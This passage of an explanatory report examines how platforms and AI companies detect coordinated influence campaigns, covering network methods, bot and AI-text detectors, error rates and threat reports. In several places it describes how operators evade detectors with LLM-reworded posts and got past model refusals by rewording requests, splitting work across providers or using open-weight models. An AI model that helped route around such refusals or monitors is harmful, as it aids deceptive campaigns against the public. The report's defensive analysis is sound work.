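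They computed similarities as in the standard method, but only for accounts that had shared at least ten different links. To choose thresholds without labels, they used density, the share of possible connections between accounts in a cluster that actually exist. They raised the thresholds for similarity and centrality together and tracked the density of the least dense cluster. They took a sharp change in that density as a sign that only accounts acting together remained. Using the least dense cluster is cautious because all the others are more tightly connected.

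The researchers also searched each platform for accounts that posted text with nearly the same meaning on the same day. Together, the link and text searches flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 Telegram channels and 25 Facebook accounts. Within X alone, the link search found only 19 of the 764 and the text search another 221, which implies that most of the rest were found by comparing X with other platforms. On each platform, at most 1.3 per cent of the flagged accounts appeared in both searches.

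On Telegram, the coordinated channels made up about 1 per cent of the total but posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated sites. They also posted AI-generated text more often than other channels did, whereas coordinated accounts on Facebook posted it less often than others.

Cinus and colleagues describe the Russian links as potential foreign interference, but the evidence does not show who ran the channels. People who like a Russian broadcaster's videos may share many of them without any contact with Moscow. The study had no list of known campaign accounts, so it could not report an accuracy score, and some of the accounts it flagged may have been ordinary publishers. On Facebook, all 16 accounts flagged for similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network, and the researchers found almost nothing misleading in their posts. A media company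 that puts the same stories on several of its pages would produce this pattern.

### When an LLM varies the wording

The simplest text detectors look for identical posts, and slightly better ones count the words two posts share. Both depend on operators reusing their text, which they did when writing new versions took time. An LLM can express the same claim in fifty ways, as it did for the Kenyan operator, and the posts may then share few words beyond the minister's name. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw this in 2020 and expected paraphrased posts to keep the same hashtags, because campaigns use hashtags to reach their audience. The weak hashtag scores in later tests suggest that many campaigns do not depend on them.

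Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much detection worsens. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to this data, written by an LLM and never posted online. Each fictional channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and usually four that promoted the campaign's claim. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels were part of each one.

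| What the detector compared | Stronger results (AUC) | Weaker results (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts with a common link: 1.00 | Posts without one: no better than chance |
| Posting times | Nearly simultaneous posts: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Words in common | Reworded claims about a named organisation: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without distinctive names: 0.74–0.80 |
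| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The detector that compares the meaning of posts was the most robust. It uses a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar lists. The model covers several languages, and the detector found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

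Quiet campaigns were harder to detect. An AUC of 0.94 means that a typical campaign channel ranked above 94 per cent of the ordinary ones, so with up to 195 ordinary channels, about a dozen would still rank above it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that, on average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

Even the perfect scores need some caution, because nearly three in ten posts in the louder campaigns carried the same claim. Real operators can dilute their message far more, as LKM seems to have done with its few articles on Congo. Luceri and colleagues also used a language model to compare meaning, but their text detector did barely better than chance. It linked two accounts if a single pair of their tweets within a year was similar enough, whereas Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted matches within six hours and adjusted for how much each channel posted.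 This difference suggests that comparing meaning works only if the method also accounts for time and volume.

Other signals, such as timing, do not depend on the text. LKM exposed itself by publishing near-identical articles within three minutes. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested detectors on "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and promoted cryptocurrency scams. Detectors based on synchronised activity and on reposts of the same tweets each identified the network with an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the behaviour-change method. AI had varied the wording, but the accounts still posted on similar schedules and boosted one another. The ordinary accounts in this test came from four older collections, so part of the difference in timing may reflect when and how researchers gathered the data.

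Common targets are harder to disguise, since a campaign exists to promote or attack something. Its accounts may have to repost the same politician, link to the same site or reply to the same journalists. In Luceri's tests, reposts of the same tweets contributed more to the combined classifier than any other behaviour. But such reposts are far from universal, and in Ariyarathne's tests the repost method scored zero on nine of the 32 campaigns. Genuine supporters also share targets, so platforms need to combine this signal with others.

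Accounts share infrastructure when they use the same devices, internet connections, payment details or web servers. Rewording posts should not hide this signal, because it comes from how the operator works. None of these academic studies tests it, because they rely on what users post in public, while platforms hold the records needed for a test. The evidence for this signal therefore comes from individual investigations, such as the one that traced LKM's sites to a single technical setup. Nobody has published comparable figures for how often it finds a campaign or implicates the wrong people.

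An AI swarm that varied its wording, timing and behaviour would weaken several of these signals at once. It would still need to push a common message to have any effect, and if it did so rarely enough to blend in with ordinary accounts, it would reach fewer people.

### Fans, activists and breaking news

A coordination network shows that accounts behave alike, but innocent people often behave alike too. Music fans agree on a time to post a hashtag, activists circulate suggested wording, and strangers rush to post about the same breaking news. Even a share button gives every reader of an article the same text to post, which can cause a false positive, meaning a genuine account or group wrongly flagged as part of a campaign.

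Nizzoli and colleagues studied the 10,782 users who reposted most in their data on the 2019 British election. The most tightly coordinated groups included two sets of activists. One was protesting against the "loan charge", a tax on people who had been paid through loans to avoid income tax. The other supported women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose. The loan-charge protesters had a coordination score of about 0.9, far above most supporters of the main parties. Both groups were small, cared about one issue and reposted the same little-known messages, which the standard method weights most heavily.

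The researchers also found that coordination was not associated with automation, so looking for bots would not have separated the honest groups from the dishonest ones. They cite Vargas and colleagues, who tested earlier coordination measures on realistic data and found that these could not distinguish activists and fan communities from covert campaigns.

Pacheco and colleagues found a similar case before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their hashtag method grouped 404 accounts on a single day, all of which had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app addressed a message to the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts were coordinated, since one program produced them. Whether they were deceptive depends on whether the users had chosen to take part and whether readers could tell that an app was posting. Investigators can't determine either from matching hashtags.

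False positives are also more common among some groups than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning detector to catch 80 per cent of the channels in a quiet campaign. Among ordinary channels, that setting also flagged 30 per cent of alternative-geopolitics channels, 29 per cent of those that compile open-source intelligence and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector based on common words made different mistakes. During the war in June 2025, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent). Some of these groups are too small for precise rates. The errors plausibly occur because channels that relay the same news agencies and official statements resemble one another. A platform that removed accounts on this evidence would silence some political communities much more than others.

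People whom a campaign has persuaded are at particular risk of being mistaken for members of it. In a simulation, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let ordinary AI-run channels read the campaign's posts. Some began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of them as members. A detector on a real platform could make the same mistake with unwitting participants, and removing them would punish people the campaign had deceived.

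Researchers can reduce these errors by requiring more activity from each account, keeping only dense clusters or combining behaviours, but they then miss smaller campaigns. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that someone always read the posts in a suspicious cluster to check whether it is malicious. Malkamäki and colleagues argue for combining evidence about content, actors and processes, because investigators can seldom verify intent directly. In practice, a cluster is a reason to look at how its accounts began, who controls them and whether they lie about themselves.

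### Why past takedowns make poor answer keys

To evaluate a detector, researchers need ground truth, a list of accounts known to belong to campaigns. Most use takedowns, sets of accounts that a platform has removed. Twitter released more than 141 such datasets from 21 countries. Luceri and colleagues point out that Twitter never explained exactly how it identified the accounts. The datasets also can include only the campaigns that Twitter found.

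Testing detectors against accounts that a platform has already removed favours detectors that resemble the platform's own. Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts. Sixty post the same links, and the platform removes them because it looks for shared links. The other 40 behave differently and stay online, so researchers count them as ordinary users. A detector that finds only the 60 will get a perfect score, while one that finds all 100 will have a measured precision of 60 per cent, because the other 40 are counted as mistakes.

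The choice of ordinary accounts adds another bias. Di Marco and colleagues describe how the researchers who compiled one widely used collection picked users who had posted the campaign's hashtags during the same period. This matches subjects sensibly, but these users are presumed innocent only because Twitter had not removed them. The sample also leaves out most of the fans and activists on other subjects whom a platform would have to avoid flagging. Most takedown data is old, too. The campaigns that Luceri and colleagues studied ended by 2020, before operators could use ChatGPT to reword their posts, so a detector that relies on repeated text may look more useful in these tests than it would be now.

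Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted invented campaigns into real data, so they knew which channels belonged to those campaigns. But researchers who invent a campaign also decide how it behaves, and they may not think of what a real operator would do. Some of the real channels could also belong to undiscovered campaigns, and the test would count those channels as ordinary.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then simulated the background as well, using 100 AI-run channels modelled on real ones. Every detector failed. The meaning detector had found one reworded campaign perfectly in real data, but its AUC for that campaign fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. This was mainly because the ordinary AI-run channels wrote such similar posts that their typical coordination score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The invented campaign channels also posted much more cover material in this version,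 which explains some of the drop. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the same could happen on real platforms as more people use LLMs to write their posts.

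## How single accounts and AI-written posts are checked

Platforms build a coordination network by comparing several active accounts, so it can't help with an account that is new or acts alone. They therefore also examine accounts one at a time, and they can test whether an AI wrote the posts. Whether a program runs an account is a separate question from whether an AI wrote its posts, because a simple program can post without any AI and a real person can post text from ChatGPT.

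### Signals on one account

| Signal | What may look suspicious | Who can see it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | A new account, or an old one that wakes after years of silence | Usually anyone | Operators also use old accounts, and every honest user was once new |
| Logins and devices | Dozens of accounts on one phone, or logins from a country that contradicts the profile | Only the platform | Families share devices, and travellers and privacy tools change the apparent location |
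| Posting rhythm | No break for sleep, or the same sequence of actions again and again | Anyone, for public posts | Newsrooms and shops schedule their posts |
| Contacts | Followers who mostly follow one another | Partly public, but only the platform sees private messages and refused friend requests | Small communities look similar |
| Profile picture | A stolen photo or an AI-generated face | Anyone | Many real people use a cartoon or an AI portrait |

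Platforms also hold phone numbers, email addresses and internet addresses, which outside researchers cannot see.

Researchers can, however, study how an account's behaviour changes over time. Ariyarathne and colleagues applied their method for doing this to about 75,000 Twitter accounts that earlier researchers had labelled as human or automated. Human accounts changed moderately, while automated ones either hardly changed or changed erratically. The method had an F1 score of 0.86. Botometer, a well-known tool from Indiana University that uses more than 1,000 features of an account, scored 0.92 on the same data.

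### The fox8 botnet

Botometer did far worse against fox8, the network of ChatGPT-written accounts, which was discovered only because its operator was careless. When ChatGPT refused a request, its reply typically included the phrase "as an AI language model", and the accounts sometimes tweeted this reply. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Most of these accounts probably weren't bots, since about three-quarters of a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, a fake news outlet. Yang and Menczer then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three.

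Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and they had 74 followers on average. They mixed original posts, replies and reposts, and some posted selfies that the operator had stolen from other sites. Botometer identified almost none of them as bots. A clearer sign was that each account had about 14 followers inside the network, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real users vary widely.

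The operator could have hidden the network with a simple filter for the telltale phrase, and Yang and Menczer expected other operators to be more careful. Fox8 has since become a standard test for detectors, although it represents only an operator who left the phrase in.

### Older detectors and newer bots

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, created a test with better-disguised accounts. They collected the activity of 1,907 real users of six news forums on Reddit, and added 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated accounts had to spread false claims about subjects such as the war in Ukraine while also discussing other news. They had realistic posting statistics and chose for themselves which posts to answer. The researchers then tried 11 detectors on this dataset, BotSim-24, and on older ones such as TwiBot-20:

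| What the detector used | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Profile statistics | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Text and profile statistics | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Text, profile and contacts | 86.8% | 89.9% |

On BotSim-24, the text detector was less accurate than simply labelling every account human, which would have been right for 66 per cent of accounts. The good result for contacts is partly an artefact of how the dataset was made. The real users had written everything before the simulation began, so none of them ever replied to a simulated account, and a detector could learn to rely on the absence of those replies.

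BotSim shows that detectors struggle with LLM-run accounts even after being retrained on examples of them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe it as evidence that detectors trained on older bots lose accuracy on these accounts, but BotSim did not test this, because its team retrained every detector on the new data. Detectors trained only on older bots would presumably have done worse.

*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used fox8 to test how well detectors trained on 13 older datasets catch newer bots. Four conventional classifiers that relied on profile data scored 23 to 36 out of 100 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for bots and for humans), which is worse than tossing a coin would score. The team's own method scored 94. It uses an LLM to summarise the theme, mood, style and purpose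 of each user's posts, and trains a second model to ignore features that only reveal which dataset an account came from.

That score may overstate how well the method works. Three of the four collections that supplied fox8's human accounts were also among the 13 training datasets, so the method may have learned the traits of those particular accounts. It scored only 77 on TwiBot-20.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report even higher accuracy in *TRACE-Bot*, with 98.5 per cent on fox8 and 97.5 per cent on BotSim-24. But each time they trained and tested their detector on parts of the same dataset. Profile information alone gave equally high accuracy on fox8 and 99 per cent on BotSim-24, whose creators had disguised the profiles. The detector may therefore be picking up traces of how researchers assembled the data.

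### How detectors of AI-written text work

One family of detectors measures how predictable the words are. An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, whereas people make odder choices. The detector runs the text through a language model and computes the average surprise:

surprise = −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. A low average suggests a machine wrote the text. But the random variation in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of words, so a 20-word post's score is about five times as noisy as a 500-word essay's. Stock phrases are also predictable even when a person writes them.

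Trained classifiers instead learn from examples of human and AI text, and work best on text that resembles those examples. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could identify the posts when the researchers assumed they knew which model had written them and had access to it. Detection became much harder when they assumed the operator had fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on chosen examples, and kept it private.

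Watermarks require the AI company's help. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before it writes each word, and slightly favours the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here g is the number of green words, and z measures how far g exceeds the number expected by chance. Suppose 70 per cent of the words in a watermarked text are green. A 20-word post would have 14 green words and a z of 1.8, which unwatermarked text would reach about 6 per cent of the time. A 200-word article would have 140 green words and a z of 5.7, which unwatermarked text would reach less than once in ten million texts.

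Editing weakens all three methods, because each new word may be less predictable, less typical of AI, or on the watermark's red list. Translation replaces every word, and it can also make a person's own argument look machine-written. Yang and Menczer add that operators who use open models could remove the watermark.

### Error rates in recent tests

*CrisisFake*, a 2026 benchmark of posts about disasters, shows how badly detectors can do on short texts. *CrisisFake* (2026) reports results for a detector built for social media, for a much more cautious configuration, and for two general LLMs acting as judges:

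| Detector | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Social media detector | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| Cautious configuration | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama as judge | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| Gemma as judge | 1.6% | 1.6% |

None of them could usefully tell the two kinds of post apart, and Llama flagged people more often than machines.

Detectors work better when they are trained on posts like the ones they will check, but they lose much of that advantage on posts from other sources. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), four ready-made detectors had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68 on single posts. The best classifier trained on the study's own data reached 0.97 on similar posts, but only 0.71 on posts from fox8.

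Long texts are easier to check. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-written. Pangram's false positives became much more common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI text. GPTZero's rose only a little with this change, but about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. Many campaign posts are mixed in this sense, including those that the Kenyan operator's team drafted and Claude polished.

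An imperfect detector can still estimate how much AI text a large collection contains, if its error rates are known:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In this formula, s is the share of AI texts that the detector flags and f is the share of human texts it flags. If s is 90 per cent, f is 2 per cent and the detector flags 24 per cent of a collection, the true share is 25 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) makes this kind of correction, using web pages from before 2022 to check for false positives, and notes that some earlier studies corrected for only one type of error or neither. The correction fails when s and f are nearly equal. With the social media detector in *CrisisFake*, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would change the estimate by 83 points. Even a good estimate for a collection doesn't identify which posts an AI wrote.

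### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of real ones, and that 0.5 per cent of all accounts are fake. Among 100,000 accounts:

| | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 500 | 99,500 |
| Accounts flagged | 475 | 995 |

Only 475 of the 1,470 flagged accounts, about 32 per cent, are fake. Most flags are wrong because the 1 per cent error rate applies to genuine accounts, which outnumber fake ones 199 to 1.

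Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier, since withdrawn, gave to each account's tweets. This method had an F1 score of 0.84 on a test set in which half the accounts were fox8 bots. When they applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815, but they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and only a few seemed suspicious. Many of the false positives had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored above the threshold.

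A platform that automatically removed accounts on the evidence in the worked example would remove two real accounts for every fake one. On a service with a billion accounts, almost ten million real people would lose their accounts. For 95 per cent of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real account in 4,000.

The same detector would be right in 99 per cent of its flags if half the accounts it examined were fake, so it is much more useful after other evidence, such as a coordination network, has narrowed the search. A second check also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If it had the same error rates, both would flag 451 fake accounts and about ten real ones. In practice the mistakes often overlap, because someone who rarely posts gives every detector little data.

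Automatic removal is therefore defensible only for signals that almost never flag real users. For weaker signals, a platform can ask the user to confirm a phone number or limit the account's reach while someone reviews it, which does less harm if the flag is wrong. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes human review and appeals as a separate stage after detection, where LLMs can help overwhelmed reviewers by summarising the evidence and drafting explanations. Xiong and colleagues warn that false positives erode trust, so appeals matter to the platform as well as the user.

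### Proof of personhood and content credentials

Proof of personhood relies on a credential rather than on guesses from behaviour. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example by looking at an identity document or scanning an iris, and then gives them a cryptographic credential. With a suitable design, a website can confirm that the credential belongs to a unique person without learning who that is, and can stop the same person from opening many accounts.

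An argument for checking credentials is that the check does not get weaker as LLMs write better. Under such a check, the Istanbul company that ran 1,000 fake accounts for Malaysia would have needed 1,000 people's credentials. A platform would not have to require a credential from everyone. Yang and Menczer mention a proposal to make accounts prove that content is organic before a large audience can see it.

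Privacy is a serious objection. An issuer that keeps poor records, or that cooperates with a government, could link a dissident's anonymous account to a name. The best-known scheme, World (formerly Worldcoin), scans irises, and Kenya suspended its enrolment in 2023 over data protection concerns, as did Spain in 2024. Such schemes can also exclude people, because hundreds of millions have no official identity document, and others live far from an enrolment site or cannot use a particular scanner.

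People can also rent out their credentials. In the "Wrong Number" scam, plenty of people were willing to like posts for a few dollars, and some would probably lend an identity for a similar sum. Having to rent credentials would still make a large network more expensive and create more witnesses, but it would do little to stop an operation that needs only a few convincing accounts.

Content credentials certify files rather than people. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where an image, video or recording came from and how it has changed. C2PA, the main technical standard, lets software detect tampering with that record. A newspaper can use it to show that a photograph came from its photographer, and an AI company can use it to label a video as AI-generated.

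The record helps most when an honest publisher wants to prove something. A missing record is very weak evidence that a file is fake, since most genuine files have none and a screenshot or an upload can remove it. In this respect, the Bangladeshi operator's videos would have looked like many real ones. The record could also expose a photographer who needs to stay anonymous, and small outlets may lack the equipment to produce it. It offers even less protection against written campaigns, because plain text loses the record when someone copies and pastes it.

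Personhood checks and AI labels are of limited use when real people knowingly post AI text. Someone who uses an LLM to translate an opinion or tidy up a complaint to a politician would pass a personhood check, and a label saying that AI helped with the wording would be accurate, but neither would be a reason to remove the post. An influencer who hides who is paying them could pass the same check and carry the same label.

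## How AI companies detect campaigns in preparation

An AI company can sometimes find a campaign during its preparation, because operators ask its models for help with work they never publish. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), operators mostly use the company's models after they obtain email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish anything.

### What each company can see

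| | AI company | Social platform |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, target lists and internal reports | Yes, if the operator enters them | Rarely |
| Instructions behind a post | Yes | No |
| Accounts that publish the post | Only by searching public posts | Yes, with login and device records |
| How people respond | Only what is public | In detail, on its own service |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a plan that no platform would have seen. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked for help with a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The team would recruit local agents and organise large events. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no real-world activity that matched these proposals, so they may never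 have attracted a client.

Target lists can identify people whom a campaign has not yet attacked in public. The UAE operator used Claude to help profile prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. The operator also compiled files on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent human rights experts) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

An AI company can often learn more from the instructions for a draft than from the draft itself. A post on X that praises Kenya's energy minister looks like an ordinary opinion, but Anthropic could also see the request for 50 such posts that would pass as spontaneous. That request is direct evidence of deceit, which a platform has to infer from how accounts behave.

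Some operators also use a model to write reports to their superiors, as the Russians behind Dark Clark did. These reports can describe offline work that leaves no trace on a platform, but the operators have a reason to exaggerate.

An AI company cannot see what happens to text after the operator copies it out of the chat, so Anthropic relies on public posts, news reports and other companies' data to find out. It also sometimes finds a campaign only after it has started publishing. LKM's sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted from December onwards, so the network ran for at least eleven weeks before the ban. Anthropic still calls this an early disruption because the sites had not built a real audience.

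### From a flag to a ban

An investigation starts with an automated flag or an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) lists the automated tools. Classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers, and a system called Clio groups large numbers of conversations by subject. Hierarchical summarisation condenses individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries, which can expose a pattern spread over hundreds of harmless-looking requests.

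Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection or investigations. A tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan operator. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, whose investigators track Russian operations, alerted it to the operation in the Central African Republic.

A flag is rarely enough to identify a campaign, because operators ask for translations, edits and website code just as other users do. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" in its October 2025 report, and says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. Its investigators use AI to sort, translate and summarise suspicious conversations. Using AI has cut some steps from days to minutes, but people still have to interpret the results.

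Investigators then look for other accounts in the same operation. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts but kept requesting the same batch of headlines, stories and image prompts. The MEK's users did not share account infrastructure but worked through the same agent platform and followed the same playbook. Staff at the Iranian institutions hid their locations with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers but named their employers in conversation.

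Investigators search online for the generated text to find out where it was posted. An exact match is strong evidence, because two people are unlikely to write the same long sentence independently. One Rybar-linked user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably affected views more than the use of AI did.

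A match between a user's text and a post does not establish who controls the account that posted it. OpenAI could not confirm how the Rybar-linked user's text reached the accounts that posted it, which also seem to have posted material from other sources. Tracing the posts can still expose a much larger operation. OpenAI began its investigation of the International Burke Institute with AI-written social media posts, which led it to the institute's website.

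The company then bans the accounts and shares indicators, details such as web domains and account names that others can search for. For LKM, these included the hosting identifier that linked its sites.

The last step is to write new detection rules. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts, so it built rules around the operation's habits. But operators can change their habits. After people began to treat long dashes as a sign of AI writing, some scammers told ChatGPT to leave them out. This removed a clue from the published text, but OpenAI could still see the request.

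### The user tied to Chinese law enforcement

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user had asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which combined hostile comments about her with complaints from made-up foreign residents and efforts to stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs.

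At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. It described a campaign that closely followed the plan and had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for the hashtags listed in the report and found a few posts using one that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". The posts were on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, and some included matching memes.

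Hardly anyone saw this material. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably did not find everything.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and had ChatGPT edit other reports about it. According to these reports, 300 people worked on influence operations in the user's province, and other provinces had similar teams. They reportedly used thousands of accounts and over 100 tactics, and posted on more than 300 foreign platforms. According to one update, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3 per cent) received over 300 shares or comments. That figure is probably more reliable than the claims about staff and accounts, because it reflects poorly on the unit.

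Several tactics used the platforms' rules against dissidents. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a target on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also claimed that they had set up dozens of accounts imitating his. In late November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name brought up impostors. These findings fit the user's claims, but OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had filed the complaints or whether they had caused the restriction.

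The user described a campaign against another account, one that supported Taiwan, in which more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments, sent terrorist images and filed false reports. Some of the reports included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. In effect, the operators were trying to create false positives by getting a platform to punish a genuine user. Both targets were still active on X at the end of November.

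OpenAI could match some of the other claims to public evidence. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023. Other claims were impossible to check, including one that operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The reports are therefore good evidence of the unit's aims and of several actions that took place, but the only evidence of the unit's size is the user's own account.

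### When companies compare findings

In early June 2024 OpenAI banned an operation that it had named "A2Z" for its frequent praise of Azerbaijan. OpenAI identified about 150 of the operation's accounts on X and Facebook. The operator used OpenAI's models to write the accounts' biographies, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies, so the ban disrupted all of these tasks at once. The known accounts stopped posting and stayed inactive through the European, British and French elections. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-written but had not come from OpenAI's models.

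In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on the same two platforms. Claude wrote replies and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic could not say whether a state was behind the work. After reading Anthropic's findings, OpenAI connected the service to the actor behind A2Z.

The operator probably moved to Claude after losing access to OpenAI's models, although the published dates do not rule out that it used both at once. Either way, the ban delayed the operator's business but did not end it.

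The two companies' reports of its reach are hard to compare. The most-followed account that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, while Anthropic wrote that the operation had "engaged with tens of thousands of authentic social media accounts". Anthropic may have mostly counted people whom the bots approached, many of whom may not have responded.

A private tip from another company can be quicker than waiting for its report. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed that someone it had acted against before was active again and told Anthropic, which then found the operation on Claude.

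Companies can also link different parts of a campaign by comparing findings. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a group of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation, Storm-2035. OpenAI used Microsoft's report to find the ChatGPT accounts used to write articles for the sites, and discovered that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then connected the Instagram account to an earlier Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly linked to Storm-2035 before.

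### What refusals achieve

A model can also decline a request, which in principle stops the work before anyone publishes it. In the published cases, operators usually found a way to continue:

| Case | What the model declined | What the operator did next |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | Planning the campaign | Apparently ran it without ChatGPT |
| Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
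| Malaysia | Several requests, including material for political defamation | Negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Used Claude for other parts of the recruitment |

Some of these refusals were more useful than others. In the Central African Republic, a broadcast that named someone as a militant could have led to that person's arrest or death, so forcing the operator to drop the names may have prevented serious harm. In Malaysia, milder wording did little to change the platform's purpose. ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Takaichi does not seem to have stopped it, and the campaign failed to find an audience for other reasons.

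Models also tend to refuse only the most blatant requests in an operation. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for one group but wrote many of the group's other posts. Claude produced about 100 batches of invented news for the Bangladeshi operator. Many requests show no sign of deceit when read alone, and a model that refused every request for a political post or a translation would be useless to honest campaigners and journalists.

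The published cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because an operator who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate and is unlikely to appear in a threat report. To measure how well refusals work, a company would have to track everyone whose request it declined and count how many stopped, reworded the request or left. Even then, it could not distinguish people who had abandoned a campaign from those who had taken it to another company.

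A refused request can also help investigators, because it remains in the company's records. The company must then decide when to ban the user. If OpenAI had closed the Chinese user's account in mid-October, it would not have seen the status report two weeks later. But while an account stays open, the operator can keep using the model for requests that it does not refuse.

### Campaigns that AI companies miss

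None of these methods works on a model an operator runs privately. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer does not see the prompts and cannot ban the user. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The posts against Takaichi that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. Some operators in China still use ChatGPT despite these alternatives, and OpenAI does not know why.

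Operators can also split a campaign across several companies' models. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024, later returned to ChatGPT to write video scripts. For some videos, it also used ChatGPT to write prompts that another company's model could turn into footage. OpenAI found the finished videos on TikTok but could not tell which service had generated them. An AI company that sees only part of a campaign may mistake a large operation for a small one.

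The public sees even less, because each company chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI, for example, described its selection of Chinese government-linked accounts as "a limited snapshot". The growing number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that campaigns are becoming more common. The number can also rise because a company has hired more investigators or improved its classifiers.

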